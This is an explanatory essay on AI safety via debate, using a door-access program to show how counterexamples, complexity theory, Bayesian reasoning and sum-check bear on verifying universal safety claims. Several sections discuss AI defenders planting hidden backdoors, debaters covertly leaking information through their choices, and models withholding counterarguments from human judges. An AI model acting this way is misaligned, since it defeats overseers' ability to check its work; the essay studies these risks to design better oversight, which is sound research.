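# Can debate with counterexamples verify that an AI output is safe on every input?

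## What is a claim of safety on all inputs, and what can a limited judge check?

AI safety via debate is a proposed way for people to supervise AI systems whose work they cannot check unaided. Two AI systems argue about whether a piece of work is sound, and a weaker judge, usually a human, decides who won. Some of the claims people would most like to check this way cover every situation that might arise, such as the claim that a program never leaks a password, that a contract has no loophole, or that an evacuation plan works wherever the fire starts. Nobody can go through all the cases, but a single bad case refutes the claim.

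Suppose a company asks an AI system to write the program that controls its doors. The program reads a 64-bit request, which encodes who is at the door and what credential they present, and outputs "grant" or "deny". It must never grant access without a valid credential. The AI delivers forty lines of code, and the company must decide whether to install them.

Suppose the program mishandles exactly one of the 2^64 possible requests, about 1.8 × 10^19. A machine that runs a billion tests a second would need about 585 years to try them all, and a million tests on random requests would find the bad one with probability about 5 in 10^14. A million such machines could test every request in about five hours, but if requests were 128 bits long, they would need about 10^16 years. Random testing is weak even against programs with many flaws. If a million random tests of 64-bit requests find no failure,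 the program could still, at the 95% confidence level, mishandle three requests per million, or some 55 trillion in total.

Even one bad request in 10^19 matters, because whoever planted or found the flaw will send exactly that request. It would hardly matter if requests arrived at random.

An engineer can settle some cases by reading the code. If line 31 grants access whenever the request equals one particular number, the engineer will spot it. But the line could instead multiply, shift and scramble the bits of the request a few hundred times and grant access if the result equals that number. The code is still short and anyone can run it, but the engineer may have no practical way to tell whether any request without a valid credential produces that number.

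Some notation makes the claim exact. Call the program y and a request x. The safety check S(y, x) runs y on x. If the program denies access, S(y, x) = 1, meaning "acceptable". If it grants access, the check looks up the credential in the company's register and returns 1 if the credential is valid and 0 if it is not. The universal safety claim is then:

for all x, S(y, x) = 1,

where x ranges over a stated set, here the 64-bit strings. A counterexample is any x in the set with S(y, x) = 0. The claim is only as good as S, of course. A program that locks everybody out passes this check on every request.

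### P, NP and co-NP

Complexity theory, the branch of computer science that classifies problems by how much computation they require, has terms for the difference between checking one request and checking all of them. An algorithm runs in polynomial time if its number of steps on an n-bit input stays below a constant times some fixed power of n, such as n³. Doubling n multiplies an n³ bound by eight. Trying every n-bit request takes 2^n runs, and doubling n squares that number.

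P is the class of yes-or-no questions that some algorithm answers in polynomial time. The question "Does this program mishandle this particular request?" is in P because answering it takes one run of the program and one lookup in the register.

NP is the class of questions whose "yes" answers have short evidence that is easy to check. *Computational Complexity* (Arora and Barak, 2007) defines it using a polynomial-time algorithm called the verifier. The answer to a question is "yes" exactly when some string, of length polynomial in the length of the question, makes the verifier accept. That string is called the certificate. "Does this program mishandle some request?" is in NP because a bad request can serve as the certificate, and the verifier can run S on it and accept if the result is 0. Membership in NP guarantees that a certificate exists whenever the answer is "yes", but not that anyone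 can find it. The only general method the book gives is to try every possible certificate, which for the door program is the 585-year search again.

In co-NP, unlike in NP, the "no" answers have certificates. "Is this program safe on every request?" is a co-NP question, since one bad request proves the "no". The "yes" has no comparable proof, and a list of requests that the program handled correctly proves it only if the list includes every possible request.

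Comparing such questions with satisfiability, or SAT, shows how hard they can get. SAT is the problem of deciding whether a formula built from true-or-false variables with AND, OR and NOT can be made true by some setting of the variables. Stephen Cook and Leonid Levin showed around 1971 that SAT is NP-complete, which means that it is in NP and that every other NP question can be translated in polynomial time into a SAT question with the same answer. Unsatisfiability, the problem of deciding whether every setting makes the formula false, is therefore co-NP-complete, and every co-NP question can be translated into it in the same way.

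Confirming that a door program is safe on every request is just as hard as confirming that a formula is unsatisfiable, because we can translate any formula into a door program. For a formula with n variables, the program reads an n-bit request as a setting of those variables and grants access only if that setting makes the formula true. If the company has revoked every credential, any grant is a breach, so the program is safe on every request exactly when the formula is unsatisfiable. A fast general method for confirming safety claims would therefore also decide unsatisfiability quickly, and through it every question in NP and co-NP.

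That result describes how the difficulty of the worst case grows as n increases, so it doesn't determine how hard a single size such as 64 bits is. Many real programs have a structure that lets an engineer or a proof tool confirm them quickly. Nobody has published a proof that even the worst case is hard. *117 Agents, 457 Checked Lemmas and No Answer Yet* (Maier, 2026) reports that, as of late November 2026, most researchers believe P and NP differ, but nobody has proved it since the question arose in 1971. On 23 November, Anthropic and then OpenAI released proofs by AI systems of a related result, VP ≠ VNP. According to *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (Aaronson, 2026), researchers had regarded this algebraic analogue as a warm-up for P ≠ NP since the late 1970s. *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets* (Basu and Sabin, 2026) reported rumors of results too dangerous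 to publish, but these remain unconfirmed. If P did equal NP, a polynomial-time algorithm could settle every claim like the one about the door program, and in principle the company would not need a debate about it.

### Which claims have this form

A safety claim belongs in co-NP if its inputs have bounded length, its check runs in polynomial time, and any counterexample can be shown to the judge. The door program meets all three conditions, but other safety claims can fail any of them.

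The bound on length has to be polynomial in the size of the problem, because otherwise a counterexample might be too long for the judge to read. If neither inputs nor running times have any limit, no algorithm can settle every such claim.

The time limit on the check also applies to the program, because S has to run it. A hostile author could submit code that runs for a century before it opens the door to the wrong person. To prevent this, the company can stop each run after a fixed number of steps and keep the door shut if the program hasn't answered, provided the installed system does the same.

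A bad door request can be written as sixteen hexadecimal digits, and the judge can check it by rerunning the program on it. Some safety claims can't be refuted by a single input. For example, a complaint that the program turns away one group of visitors more often than another concerns many requests.

As in the door example, a document is a fixed output with varying inputs. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) uses the motivating example of an AI that drafts a law or a contract, where misplaced commas have cost companies and governments millions of dollars. Here y is the text, x is a set of facts someone later applies it to, and S is a judgement of whether the text gives an acceptable result on those facts. For a plan, x is a possible course of events.

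"This model behaves well on every prompt" looks similar but is a different sort of claim. Now y is the whole neural network, with perhaps billions of parameters, and its developer may replace it next month. Many systems also pick their words partly at random, so a prompt that causes no trouble today may cause some tomorrow. Freezing the network, capping the length of prompts and fixing the random numbers puts the claim in co-NP form. A bad prompt is then a certificate that the claim is false, though it may be hard to find. *Computational Complexity Theory*, a research agenda from the UK's AI Security Institute, describes models with a backdoor, which behave differently on one trigger input, and warns that detecting the backdoor before the trigger arrives may be impossible. In any case, a verdict on the door program applies only to those forty lines and is no evidence that the next program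 from the same AI will be safe.

### The judge in the model and the judge in the room

The idea of using debate for such problems goes back to *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018), which proposed training two AI agents to argue against each other in short statements while a human decides which gave the more true and useful information. One agent's win is the other's loss. The proposal depends on the hope that refuting a lie is easier than telling one, which the paper treats as an empirical question for each setting. In the door example, a defender says the program is safe, a refuter tries to produce a request on which it fails, and the judge checks that request.

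Proving anything about this arrangement requires a definition of a limited judge. Irving and colleagues replace the human with an arbitrary polynomial-time algorithm and put no limit on the debaters' computing power. This is a crude substitute for a human, but it lets us compare judges by the class of problems they can solve. A judge working alone can solve problems in P. A judge who can also check an answer supplied by someone else can solve problems in NP, and letting an opponent object to that answer extends the judge's reach further. Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate*, likewise describe early work on debate as assuming a human who could solve only problems in P and an AI that could solve vastly harder ones.

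Nobody can write down a person's judgement as an algorithm, so later theory adds an oracle, a black box that answers yes-or-no questions. An algorithm gets each answer in one step and cannot see how the box reached it. Suppose the company's rule also admits people in a genuine emergency, and the request carries a code for the reason and the time. The security officer decides whether a burst pipe at three in the morning qualifies. The safety check then consults the officer as an oracle. The definition of NP stays the same except that the verifier may also consult the oracle, and a bad request is still a certificate. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) uses this model, with debaters and judge as algorithms that can all query the same human judgement. It notes that all earlier theoretical work on debate also treated that judgement as a black box.

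In several ways, the model assumes a more capable judge than a real one. For example, it allows the judge any polynomial number of steps, even n^10, which a security officer would not have time to carry out. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) address part of this problem in *Debate is efficient with your time* by counting how many bits of a debate the judge must inspect, a number that can be far smaller than the length of the debate.

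A more serious omission is human error. If the officer's answer defines what counts as an emergency, the officer cannot be wrong about it, but real officers make mistakes and get tired. Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, model a human who may get a check wrong. The person's reliability depends on effort, mental load and expertise, and the number of checks is limited to reflect fatigue. A check that takes an algorithm almost no computation can be hard for a person. Adding more checks does not simply solve the problem, because their protocol rejects a claim if a single check fails. If a reviewer carries out each check correctly 98% of the time and must pass a claim on twenty checks to accept it, the protocol guarantees only about a 67% chance of accepting a true claim.

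A panel of judges can outvote independent errors, but UK AISI points out that human biases are strongly correlated across judges and over time. If most of the panel shares a mistake, a majority vote will confirm it. Irving and colleagues suggest majority voting as one remedy for belief bias, the tendency to rate an argument by whether one already believes its conclusion. *Confirmation bias* (2025) addresses a related problem, in which judges' beliefs about an AI system colour their evaluation of it. Shared biases matter a great deal for the contract but hardly at all for the door program, because comparing a credential with a register leaves little room for opinion.

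The judge's mistakes also do damage when developers use its verdicts to train the debaters. Lechner and colleagues treat debate as a learning problem in which the debaters must infer the judge's standard from its verdicts. For any constant d above 1, they construct problems that the best deterministic learner masters after at most d mistakes if the judge is reliable. If the judge errs in k rounds, every learner's mistakes grow at least in proportion to d times k. In ordinary online learning, where the learner sees a label after each guess, k wrong labels add roughly k mistakes plus a term that grows more slowly.

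## How does a single counterexample decide the claim, and what does each verdict prove?

For the door program, the debate takes a single move. The defender asserts that the program y is safe on every request, and the refuter either sends one request x or passes. If the refuter sends x, the judge checks that it is a 64-bit string and computes S(y, x). The judge rules "unsafe" if the result is 0 and "safe" in every other case, including a pass.

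The verdict is correct if the refuter sends a bad request whenever one exists. If y is safe, S(y, x) = 1 for every request, so nothing the refuter sends can make the judge rule "unsafe". If y is unsafe, a bad request exists, so the refuter sends one, and the judge computes S(y, x) = 0 and rules "unsafe". The judge runs the check at most once, compared with 2^64 times for exhaustive testing, and doesn't have to understand the forty lines of code.

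The rules also give a refuter that aims to win a reason to send any valid counterexample it has, because it can't win without one. It gains nothing by bluffing with a harmless request, since it loses just as it would by passing. The judge has to run the check once to reject the bluff.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues, in their 2023 paper on doubly-efficient debate, divide such a guarantee into two halves. Completeness means that an honest defender of a true claim wins with high probability against any opponent. Soundness means the same for an honest refuter of a false claim. The one-move debate achieves both with certainty. The defender of a safe program has no work to do, but the refuter of an unsafe one may need to do the 585-year search, which the protocol shifts from the judge to the refuter. Unlike the original model, the 2023 definition also limits the honest debaters' computing time, and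 a refuter that has to search blindly would exceed any such limit.

### How longer debates reach harder questions

In 2018, Irving and colleagues set out a hierarchy of debates by length and asked which questions about an input q each length can settle. The one-move debate is near the bottom of this hierarchy. The table below adds the door program to their scheme. In it, H is their polynomial-time judge, ∃ means "there is" and ∀ means "for all".

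| Moves | Question settled | Class | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | H(q) | P | Does this program mishandle this request? |
| One, by the side arguing "yes" | ∃x H(q, x) | NP | Does this program mishandle some request? |
| One, by the side arguing "no" | ∀x H(q, x) | co-NP | Is this program safe on every request? |
| Two | ∃y ∀x H(q, y, x) | Σ₂P (Sigma-2) | Is there a forty-line program that is right on every request? |
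| A fixed number n | ∃x₀ ∀x₁ ∃x₂ …, n in all | ΣₙP | Can the first player force a win within n moves? |
| Polynomially many | ∃x₀ ∀x₁ … | PSPACE | Can the first player force a win at Go with a limit on turns? |

The original table, in which the first speaker always argues for "yes", has no co-NP row. Lechner and colleagues place both NP and co-NP on the first level.

In the two-move example, "right" means that the program admits everyone with a valid credential and nobody else. If the program only had to keep out people without one, a program that admitted nobody would settle the question. The example sits one level higher because confirming that a candidate program is right on every request is itself a co-NP question, so the judge can't use the program alone as a certificate. The judge needs a second move, in which the refuter attacks the candidate. Complexity theorists widely believe that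 every level contains questions that the levels below do not, but they have no proof, and if P equalled NP, all the fixed levels would collapse into P.

An AI that writes a program and then defends it seems to play the two-move game, but what an "unsafe" verdict proves depends on how good the defender is. If the defender would find a correct forty-line program whenever one exists, its defeat proves that none exists. A real defender may miss one, so its defeat proves only that this program fails, and the company can ask for another. The company needs only the one-move debate to decide whether to install the program it has.

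Irving and colleagues use the choice of a holiday destination to show why a debate might need more than two moves. Alice proposes Alaska, and Bob answers with Bali. If the judge can compare any two destinations, those two moves are enough, because Alice can win only by naming the best place at the start. But Alice may know that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob may know of an expedited service that takes two weeks. Each reply corrects a comparison that the judge would otherwise have got wrong.

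With polynomially many moves, debate can answer any question in PSPACE, the class of questions that an algorithm can answer using memory polynomial in the size of the question, however long it takes. Irving and colleagues proved that for every problem in this class there is a polynomial-time judge for whom optimal play gives the right answer, a result often written DEBATE = PSPACE. Their proof uses the standard result that any PSPACE question can be rewritten as a formula of the kind in the last row of the table, with polynomially many alternations of ∃ and ∀. The debater arguing "yes" chooses the values after each ∃ and the opponent chooses those after each ∀, so the "yes" side can force a win exactly when the formula is true. Debates of this length cannot answer questions outside PSPACE, because a machine can work out who wins by trying every line of play in turn and keeping only the current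 one in memory.

A debate with many rounds can settle an exact count, which a single bad input cannot. Suppose Alice states how many prime numbers lie below 2^64. She must also state how many lie in each half of the range, and the judge checks that the two figures add up to the total. If her total is wrong, at least one of the halves is wrong too, and Bob picks a wrong one. Alice then splits that half, and after 64 rounds they reach a single number, which the judge tests for primality. If the judge runs the safety check instead of the primality test, the same 64 rounds settle exactly how many requests the door program mishandles.

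Brown-Cohen and colleagues proved in 2026 that a judge can decide every problem in PSPACE/poly while reading only a number of bits proportional to the logarithm of the input's length. PSPACE/poly is slightly larger than PSPACE because the judge may also use some fixed advice for each input length. The proof uses a counterexample debate about the judge's own calculation. One debater writes out the result of every elementary step, the other points to a step that doesn't follow from its inputs, and the judge checks only that step. For a calculation of a million steps, the judge reads about 23 bits.

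These theorems all assume that the debaters have unlimited computing power and play optimally. In the counting debate, for instance, Alice has to know the exact number of primes in every range that Bob might choose. Irving and colleagues call their complexity results analogies and don't expect practical machine learning to reach all of PSPACE. Since no practical system plays optimally, they hope that near-optimal debaters will still try to be honest, but admit that this hope is far from a solid argument. Lechner and colleagues raise the more basic objection that proving a winning strategy exists does not provide a way to find it. They also doubt that any AI, however advanced, will solve the worst cases of NP-hard problems. Its advantage over people more likely comes from what it has learned about the cases that come up in practice. If so, a refuter will be good at finding the kinds of flaws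 it has seen before, but there is no reason to expect it to be as good at finding flaws that someone has designed to be unfamiliar.

### What a counterexample proves

A valid counterexample proves the program unsafe, no matter who sent it or why. The refuter may belong to a rival company that wants the contract, or it may have found the request by luck, but the judge still runs the program on the request and sees the door open for someone without a credential. Anyone with the program, the request and the register can repeat the check a year after the debate.

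A valid counterexample x proves that y fails on x, but not how many other requests y mishandles. If the defender adds a line to y that denies x, thousands of similar failures can remain, and the debate has to start again because the patched y is a new program.

A correct verdict also doesn't show whether the refuter is doing something besides refuting the claim. Suppose the program mishandles 1,024 requests. The refuter wins with any of them, so its choice can carry ten bits of information to someone who reads the debate and knows how the choice encodes it. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) studies this kind of freedom in a longer protocol, where a debater reports probabilities that need only be roughly right. The debater can adjust its reports within the tolerance to disclose information about an unrelated question without lowering its chance of winning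 by much. The leak in each round may be tiny, but the total can grow in proportion to the number of rounds. The one-move debate leaves some room for this, but less, because the refuter sends only one short message.

### How much silence is worth

A "safe" verdict has no comparable proof. The refuter either passed or submitted a request that the program handled correctly, and either could happen with an unsafe program. The lack of a counterexample supports the claim only to the extent that the refuter would have found a flaw if there had been one.

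Other debate protocols also treat silence as acceptance. In the cross-examination version that Holland and colleagues analyse, the defender wins if the challenger never objects. In the 2023 proposal by Brown-Cohen and colleagues, human judges take part only during training. After training, users trust the first model's answer as long as the second points out no flaw.

For some questions, the judge doesn't have to rely on the refuter's silence. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, a 2025 paper on a later protocol, focuses on problems where a correct "yes" and a correct "no" each have a proof that the judge can check with the help of human judgement. The door program's defender has no such proof in general, so the judge has to decide how much evidence the refuter's silence provides.

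Bayes' rule gives the answer. Let p be the probability, before the debate, that the program has a flaw, meaning at least one bad request. Let r be the find rate, the probability that the refuter presents a valid counterexample if one exists. The refuter stays silent on a flawed program with probability 1 − r, and on a safe program it can never produce a valid counterexample. After silence, the probability of a flaw is therefore

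p(1 − r) / (1 − pr).

The numerator is the chance that the program is flawed and the refuter misses it. The denominator is the chance of silence for either reason. Take 1,000 programs, of which 10% are flawed:

| Find rate r | Flawed programs exposed | Flawed programs missed | Safe programs | Chance of a flaw after silence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 90 | 10 | 900 | 1.1% |
| 50% | 50 | 50 | 900 | 5.3% |
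| 9% | 9 | 91 | 900 | 9.2% |

With a find rate of 9%, the debate lowers the company's risk only from 10% to 9.2%. Even a 90% find rate may be too low. The refuter would have to catch about 99.999% of flawed programs to reduce the risk from 10% to one in a million.

The find rate counts only flaws that the refuter both finds and reports. A refuter that finds 95% of flaws but reports only 60% of those it finds has a find rate of 57%. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025) warn in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* that a model might avoid using certain good counterarguments during training because it does not want humans to know about them.

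Both p and r are estimates, and a wrong r can do serious damage. Air France Flight 447 crashed into the Atlantic in June 2009, and for 31 days two ships listened for the beacons on its flight recorders without hearing them. The French investigators later asked Stone, Keller and colleagues to work out where the wreck was most likely to be. Their paper, *Search for the Wreckage of Air France Flight AF 447* (2014), estimates that the ships would have detected at least one beacon with probability 77% if the wreck lay within range of their tracks. The team allowed for beacons breaking in the crash and capped the sensors' detection rate at 90% because operators' and manufacturers' figures tend to be optimistic.

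With a find rate of 77%, hearing no signal would cut a region's share of the probability from 50% to about 19%. But the wreck lay in an area that the ships had covered thoroughly. Investigators recovered one beacon and found that it gave no signal even with a fully charged battery. If the other had failed too, as Stone and colleagues think likely, the ships' real find rate was zero, and hearing no signal should not have changed the probabilities. The team had enough doubts to draw up a second map that assumed both beacons had failed, and the wreck was in a high-probability part of that map.

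More listening would not have helped, because every pass depended on the same two beacons. Running the refuter again has the same problem. If each attempt had an independent 50% chance of exposing a flaw, ten silent attempts would reduce the company's 10% risk to about 0.01%. But if the refuter always catches the same half of all flaws and always misses the other half, its find rate is still 50%, yet the first silent attempt lowers the risk to 5.3% and the next nine don't lower it further. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) shows a similar problem in ordinary software testing, using a nuclear plant's protection system as its example. Assuming that tests are independent can make an assessment extremely optimistic, because software with an unacceptably high failure rate may still be very likely to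 pass a long series of tests.

### When the defender chooses the flaw

A find rate is an average over some collection of flaws, and a hostile defender need not choose its flaws from that collection. Suppose the company measures its refuter on programs whose flaws it already knows, and the refuter finds 90% of them. Nine in ten of these flaws are plain, such as a line that grants access to one particular number, and the refuter finds 99% of those. The rest scramble the request before comparing it with the secret number, and the refuter finds only 9% of them.

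If the defender is honest and makes mistakes like the ones in the test, silence lowers a 10% risk to 1.1%. Suppose instead that the 10% is the chance that the defender has planted a flaw. A defender that wants the flaw to survive will scramble it, so the relevant find rate is 9% and the risk after silence is 9.2%. If the defender can plant a flaw that only it knows how to trigger, the find rate may be zero, which would leave the risk at 10%. The debaters' motives therefore affect how much silence lowers the risk, but not whether a counterexample is valid.

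In the standard search problem that Stone and colleagues describe, each location has a fixed probability of holding the wreck, and the planner divides a limited number of hours among the locations to maximise the overall chance of finding it. Planners can work with this average because the wreck's location doesn't depend on how they search. But a defender that knows how the refuter divides its time can plant the kind of flaw the refuter is least likely to find, so the refuter should maximise its lowest find rate across all the kinds of flaw the defender could plant.

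This protection can greatly lower the share of flaws found on average. Suppose a refuter has ten hours to search a program. Each hour looking for plain flaws raises its chance of finding one by 20 percentage points, up to 100%, and each hour on scrambled flaws adds 5 points. If nine flaws in ten are plain, the refuter gets the best average by spending five hours on each kind. It then finds every plain flaw and 25% of the scrambled ones, or 92.5% overall. It gets the best guarantee by spending two hours on plain flaws and eight on scrambled ones, which gives a 40% chance for each kind.

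| Division of the ten hours | Risk after silence, honest mistakes | Risk after silence, flaw chosen by the defender |
|---|---|---|
| Five on plain flaws, five on scrambled | 0.8% | 7.7% |
| Two on plain flaws, eight on scrambled | 6.3% | 6.3% |

Both rows start from a risk of 10%. In this example, the company gives up most of the refuter's value against honest mistakes for a small gain against a planted flaw. Whether that trade is worth making depends on how likely the company thinks sabotage is, and the debate provides little evidence about that.

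A low overall error rate has the same weakness. Buhl and colleagues outline an argument that debate training could keep an AI research agent's share of wrong outputs below some limit. They worry most about an agent that puts its harmful outputs exactly where the human judges can't catch them. They therefore assume that each remaining error does as much harm as it can, and they restrict the argument to low-stakes settings, where it takes many bad outputs to cause an unacceptable outcome. The door program is not in such a setting. If a company installs 1,000 of these programs and 1% have a flaw, an intruder who knows the right request for one of the ten flawed programs can get in by sending it once.

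## Why not ask one AI to prove the output safe?

The company could drop the refuter and ask the AI that wrote the door program to prove it safe. A proof would cover all 2^64 requests, so nobody would have to estimate how strongly the refuter's failure to produce a counterexample suggests that the program is safe.

The simplest kind of proof is a text that the judge checks alone. Engineers write machine-checked proofs for particular programs, but probably not every safe program has a short one. If every safe program had a proof of length polynomial in the program's size, that proof would be a certificate for "yes", and the question "Is this program safe on every request?" would be in NP. Every co-NP question translates into that one, so co-NP would lie inside NP and the two classes would be equal.

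Most complexity theorists expect NP and co-NP to differ, though nobody has proved it. If they do differ, then for any proof format the judge accepts and any polynomial limit on proof length, some safe programs have no proof within the limit. A more capable AI would not help, because no such proof exists. The company's forty lines may still have a short proof, since only some programs would lack one.

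### Proof by questioning

In an interactive proof, the judge can question the prover and accept a small chance of error, which a reader of a written proof cannot do. Chang, Chor and colleagues (1992), in *The Random Oracle Hypothesis is False*, describe a prover with unlimited computing power and a judge that works in polynomial time and can toss coins the prover cannot see. An honest prover must convince the judge of a true claim with probability above 2/3, and no prover may convince the judge of a false claim with probability 1/3 or more. Repeating the procedure and taking the majority result can make both error probabilities as small as desired.

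Their example uses two graphs, which are sets of points joined by lines. The prover claims that no relabelling of the points turns one graph into the other. For graphs with 20 points, this universal claim covers about 2.4 × 10^18 relabellings. The judge secretly picks one of the two graphs, shuffles its labels and asks the prover which graph it was. If the claim is true, the prover can always tell. If it is false, the two are the same graph with different labels, so the shuffled copy doesn't reveal which one the judge picked and the prover can only guess. The chance of guessing correctly 20 times in a row is about one in a million.

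That trick depends on the symmetry of graphs, and for some years researchers doubted that anything like it would work for all of co-NP. Lance Fortnow recalls in *The Role of Relativization in Complexity Theory* that he and Michael Sipser conjectured it would not. Then Lund, Fortnow and colleagues (1992) proved in *Algebraic Methods for Interactive Proof Systems* that every co-NP question has an interactive proof with a single prover. Shamir (1992) went further in *IP = PSPACE*, showing that such proofs cover exactly the problems solvable with polynomial memory. *Lecture Notes 22* dates the two results to 13 and 26 December 1989.

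A judge of a debate with polynomially many moves can also decide exactly the problems in PSPACE, so by this measure, adding a second AI doesn't let the judge decide any more problems.

### Sum-check on a two-bit door

These results rely on a protocol called sum-check. Lund and colleagues first used it on the permanent, a number computed from a matrix. They credit the version for logical formulas to Babai and Fortnow, and to Shamir.

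Shrink the door program until a request has only two bits, x1 and x2, and suppose the company has revoked every credential, so that any opening of the door is a violation. The program opens the door exactly when this formula is true:

(x1 or x2) and not x1 and not x2.

No request makes the formula true, so the program is safe. This is obvious for a formula this short, but the judge will follow a procedure that also works on formulas too long to check by inspection.

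First the judge turns the formula into a polynomial by writing "not a" as 1 − a, "a and b" as ab, and "a or b" as a + b − ab. The result is

g(x1, x2) = (x1 + x2 − x1x2)(1 − x1)(1 − x2).

On each of the four requests, g equals 1 if the program commits a violation and 0 if it doesn't. The sum of g is the number of violations, which the prover claims is 0. Everyone calculates modulo 7, keeping only the remainder after division by 7, so −6 becomes 1 and 61 becomes 5. The count can't exceed four, so a remainder of 0 means there are no violations.

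In the first round the prover adds up g over both values of x2 and leaves x1 as an unknown X. For x2 = 0, g is X(1 − X), and for x2 = 1 it is 0, so the prover sends

g1(X) = X − X².

The judge checks that g1(0) + g1(1) = 0, as claimed. It then picks a random number from 0 to 6, say 3, and computes g1(3) = 3 − 9 = −6, which is 1 modulo 7. The prover now has to show that g(3, 0) + g(3, 1) = 1.

In the second round the prover sends g with 3 in place of x1:

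g2(X) = (3 − 2X)(−2)(1 − X) = 1 + 3X + 3X².

The judge checks that g2(0) + g2(1) = 1 + 0 = 1, picks another random number, say 4, and computes g2(4) = 61, which is 5 modulo 7. It then computes g(3, 4) = (3 + 4 − 12)(−2)(−3) = −30, which is also 5 modulo 7. The values match, so the judge accepts. It has evaluated g at only one point and has not tried any of the four requests.

To see how the procedure catches a lie, delete "and not x2" from the formula. The program now opens the door for the request 01. Suppose the prover still claims that there are no violations and sends the same two messages as before:

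| | Lying prover | Truth for the flawed program |
|---|---|---|
| Number of violations | 0 | 1 |
| First message | X − X² | 1 − X² |
| Its value at X = 3 | 1 | 6 |
| Second message | 1 + 3X + 3X² | 1 + 4X |
| Its value at X = 4 | 5 | 3 |

Both messages pass the judge's sum checks. But at the last step, the judge uses the flawed program's formula to compute 3, while the prover's message gives 5, so the judge rejects.

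Polynomials expose the lie because they spread a single fault over many points. The safe formula and the flawed one differ on one request in four, but their polynomials differ on 31 of the 49 pairs of numbers modulo 7. For a large prime p, the polynomials agree on only about 3/p of the pairs.

A lying prover can still succeed by luck. If the judge had picked 1 in the first round, the false message and the true one would have agreed at that value, and the prover could have answered honestly from then on. MIT's *SumCheck* (2026), a set of lecture notes, bounds the chance that a false claim survives by md/p, where m is the number of variables, d is the highest power of any one of them, and p is the prime. For the two-bit door, the bound is 4/7, which is too high to be useful. A real program also needs extra variables for the intermediate results of its calculation, but even with 10,000 variables,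 powers up to 100 and a 128-bit prime, the chance is below one in 10^32, which gives the company more confidence than a refuter's failure to find a counterexample could.

To write its first message, the prover has to add up g over every combination of the remaining variables. Its total work is roughly m × 2^m evaluations of g, according to the notes. For 64-bit requests, the prover faces the 585-year search again, even if the extra variables add no work. A refuter may know where to look for a bad request. If it doesn't, it faces the same search but can stop at the first one it finds. The prover has to complete the sum even if it already knows that the program is safe.

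Later protocols require less work from the prover. One by Goldwasser, Kalai and Rothblum, which MIT's notes build entirely out of sum-checks, keeps the prover's work polynomial in the size of the computation being proved. For a universal claim, though, the obvious computation to prove is a test of every input.

### The officer and the request (3, 4)

In the last step of sum-check, the judge needs the value of g(3, 4). No request has a first bit of 3, but the judge has the formula and can put any numbers into it.

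Suppose the safety check consults the security officer about emergencies, and the two bits encode four situations, such as a burst pipe at three in the morning. The officer can judge all four, but can't judge the code (3, 4) because it doesn't describe any situation.

The judge could try to work out the missing value from the officer's real answers. Write J for those answers, with 1 for "emergency" and 0 for "no emergency". Exactly one polynomial agrees with J on the four codes and contains no power of x1 or x2 above the first. At (3, 4) it equals

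6J(0, 0) − 8J(0, 1) − 9J(1, 0) + 12J(1, 1).

None of these four weights is zero modulo 7, so the judge needs all four answers. With 64-bit requests, the judge would need 2^64 answers, and the officer would have to go through the exhaustive test in person. The judge can't rely on the prover for the value either, because a dishonest prover would supply whatever number makes the last check pass.

Fortnow likewise traces the power of interactive proofs to algebra. He shows that IP = PSPACE still holds for oracles that have an algebraic extension of this kind, however complicated the underlying questions are, but a person acting as the oracle has no such extension.

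### A claim that no single prover can establish

A result relativises if it still holds when every party may consult the same oracle. Lund and colleagues pointed out that their result does not relativise, because Fortnow and Sipser had already constructed an oracle for which some co-NP questions have no interactive proof. Chang and colleagues proved that almost every oracle has this property. If fair coin tosses decide each of the oracle's answers, then with probability 1 some co-NP question about that oracle has no interactive proof.

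The question is whether a universal claim is true. The oracle answers "yes" or "no" to every string of n bits, and the claim concerns 2^(n/2) separate segments, each made of n/2 neighbouring strings. It says that no segment consists entirely of "yes" strings. With n = 64, there are about 4.3 billion segments of 32 strings. Each segment could stand for a possible emergency and its strings for the 32 safeguards that apply in it, with the oracle answering "yes" when an expert judges that a safeguard would fail. The plan is safe if at least one safeguard holds in every emergency. If a fair coin flip decides each answer, the claim is true about 37% of the time, and exactly one segment violates it about as often.

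The proof relies on the judge being able to check only a small fraction of the oracle's answers. Suppose the judge can ask the oracle at most a million questions, and that for some oracle the claim is true and an honest prover convinces the judge with probability above 2/3. Now suppose every answer in one segment is changed to "yes". The claim is now false, but a dishonest prover can send the same messages the honest prover would have sent before the change. The judge can notice the change only by asking about that segment. With a million questions, at most three million segments can have a 1/3 or greater chance of being asked about. If the change is in any of the other 99.9% of segments, the judge still accepts with probability above 1/3, which violates the definition of an interactive proof.

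Chang and colleagues count such failures and show that for every large enough n, the judge errs on more than a third of all oracles. A valid proof system has to work for every n, but the share of oracles on which a given judge has not yet failed shrinks to zero as n grows.

A refuter settles the same claim in one move by naming the bad segment. The judge then asks the oracle about the n/2 strings in that segment, which takes 32 questions in this case, although the refuter may have needed billions of questions to find it.

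Replacing the refuter with more provers on the same side doesn't help, because none of them gains by pointing the judge to the bad segment. Without an oracle, provers that cannot talk to each other are even more powerful than a single one. Babai, Fortnow and Lund proved that they can convince a judge of the answer to any question in NEXP, the class whose certificates may be exponentially long. But Chang and colleagues state, without giving the proof, that their result about co-NP extends to such provers.

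The result depends on the gap between 2/3 and 1/3. Chang and colleagues also define a looser kind of proof, in which an honest prover only has to convince the judge more than half the time and a liar must succeed less than half the time. One prover can then handle all of PSPACE with any oracle. But the two probabilities may differ by an exponentially small amount, in which case the judge would need exponentially many repetitions to tell them apart.

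### Why debate still works with a black box

In the one-move debate, the judge asks the officer only about the request that the refuter names, which is a real request. In longer debates, the debaters choose only zeros and ones, so any question to the officer still concerns a situation that could occur. The proof that debate can decide any problem in PSPACE works without changes when the formula contains calls to an oracle.

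The alignment team at UK AISI has concluded from this contrast that a result about interactive proofs has to relativise to be relevant to AI safety. *How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) quotes this rule, which is useful for filtering results but easy to overinterpret.

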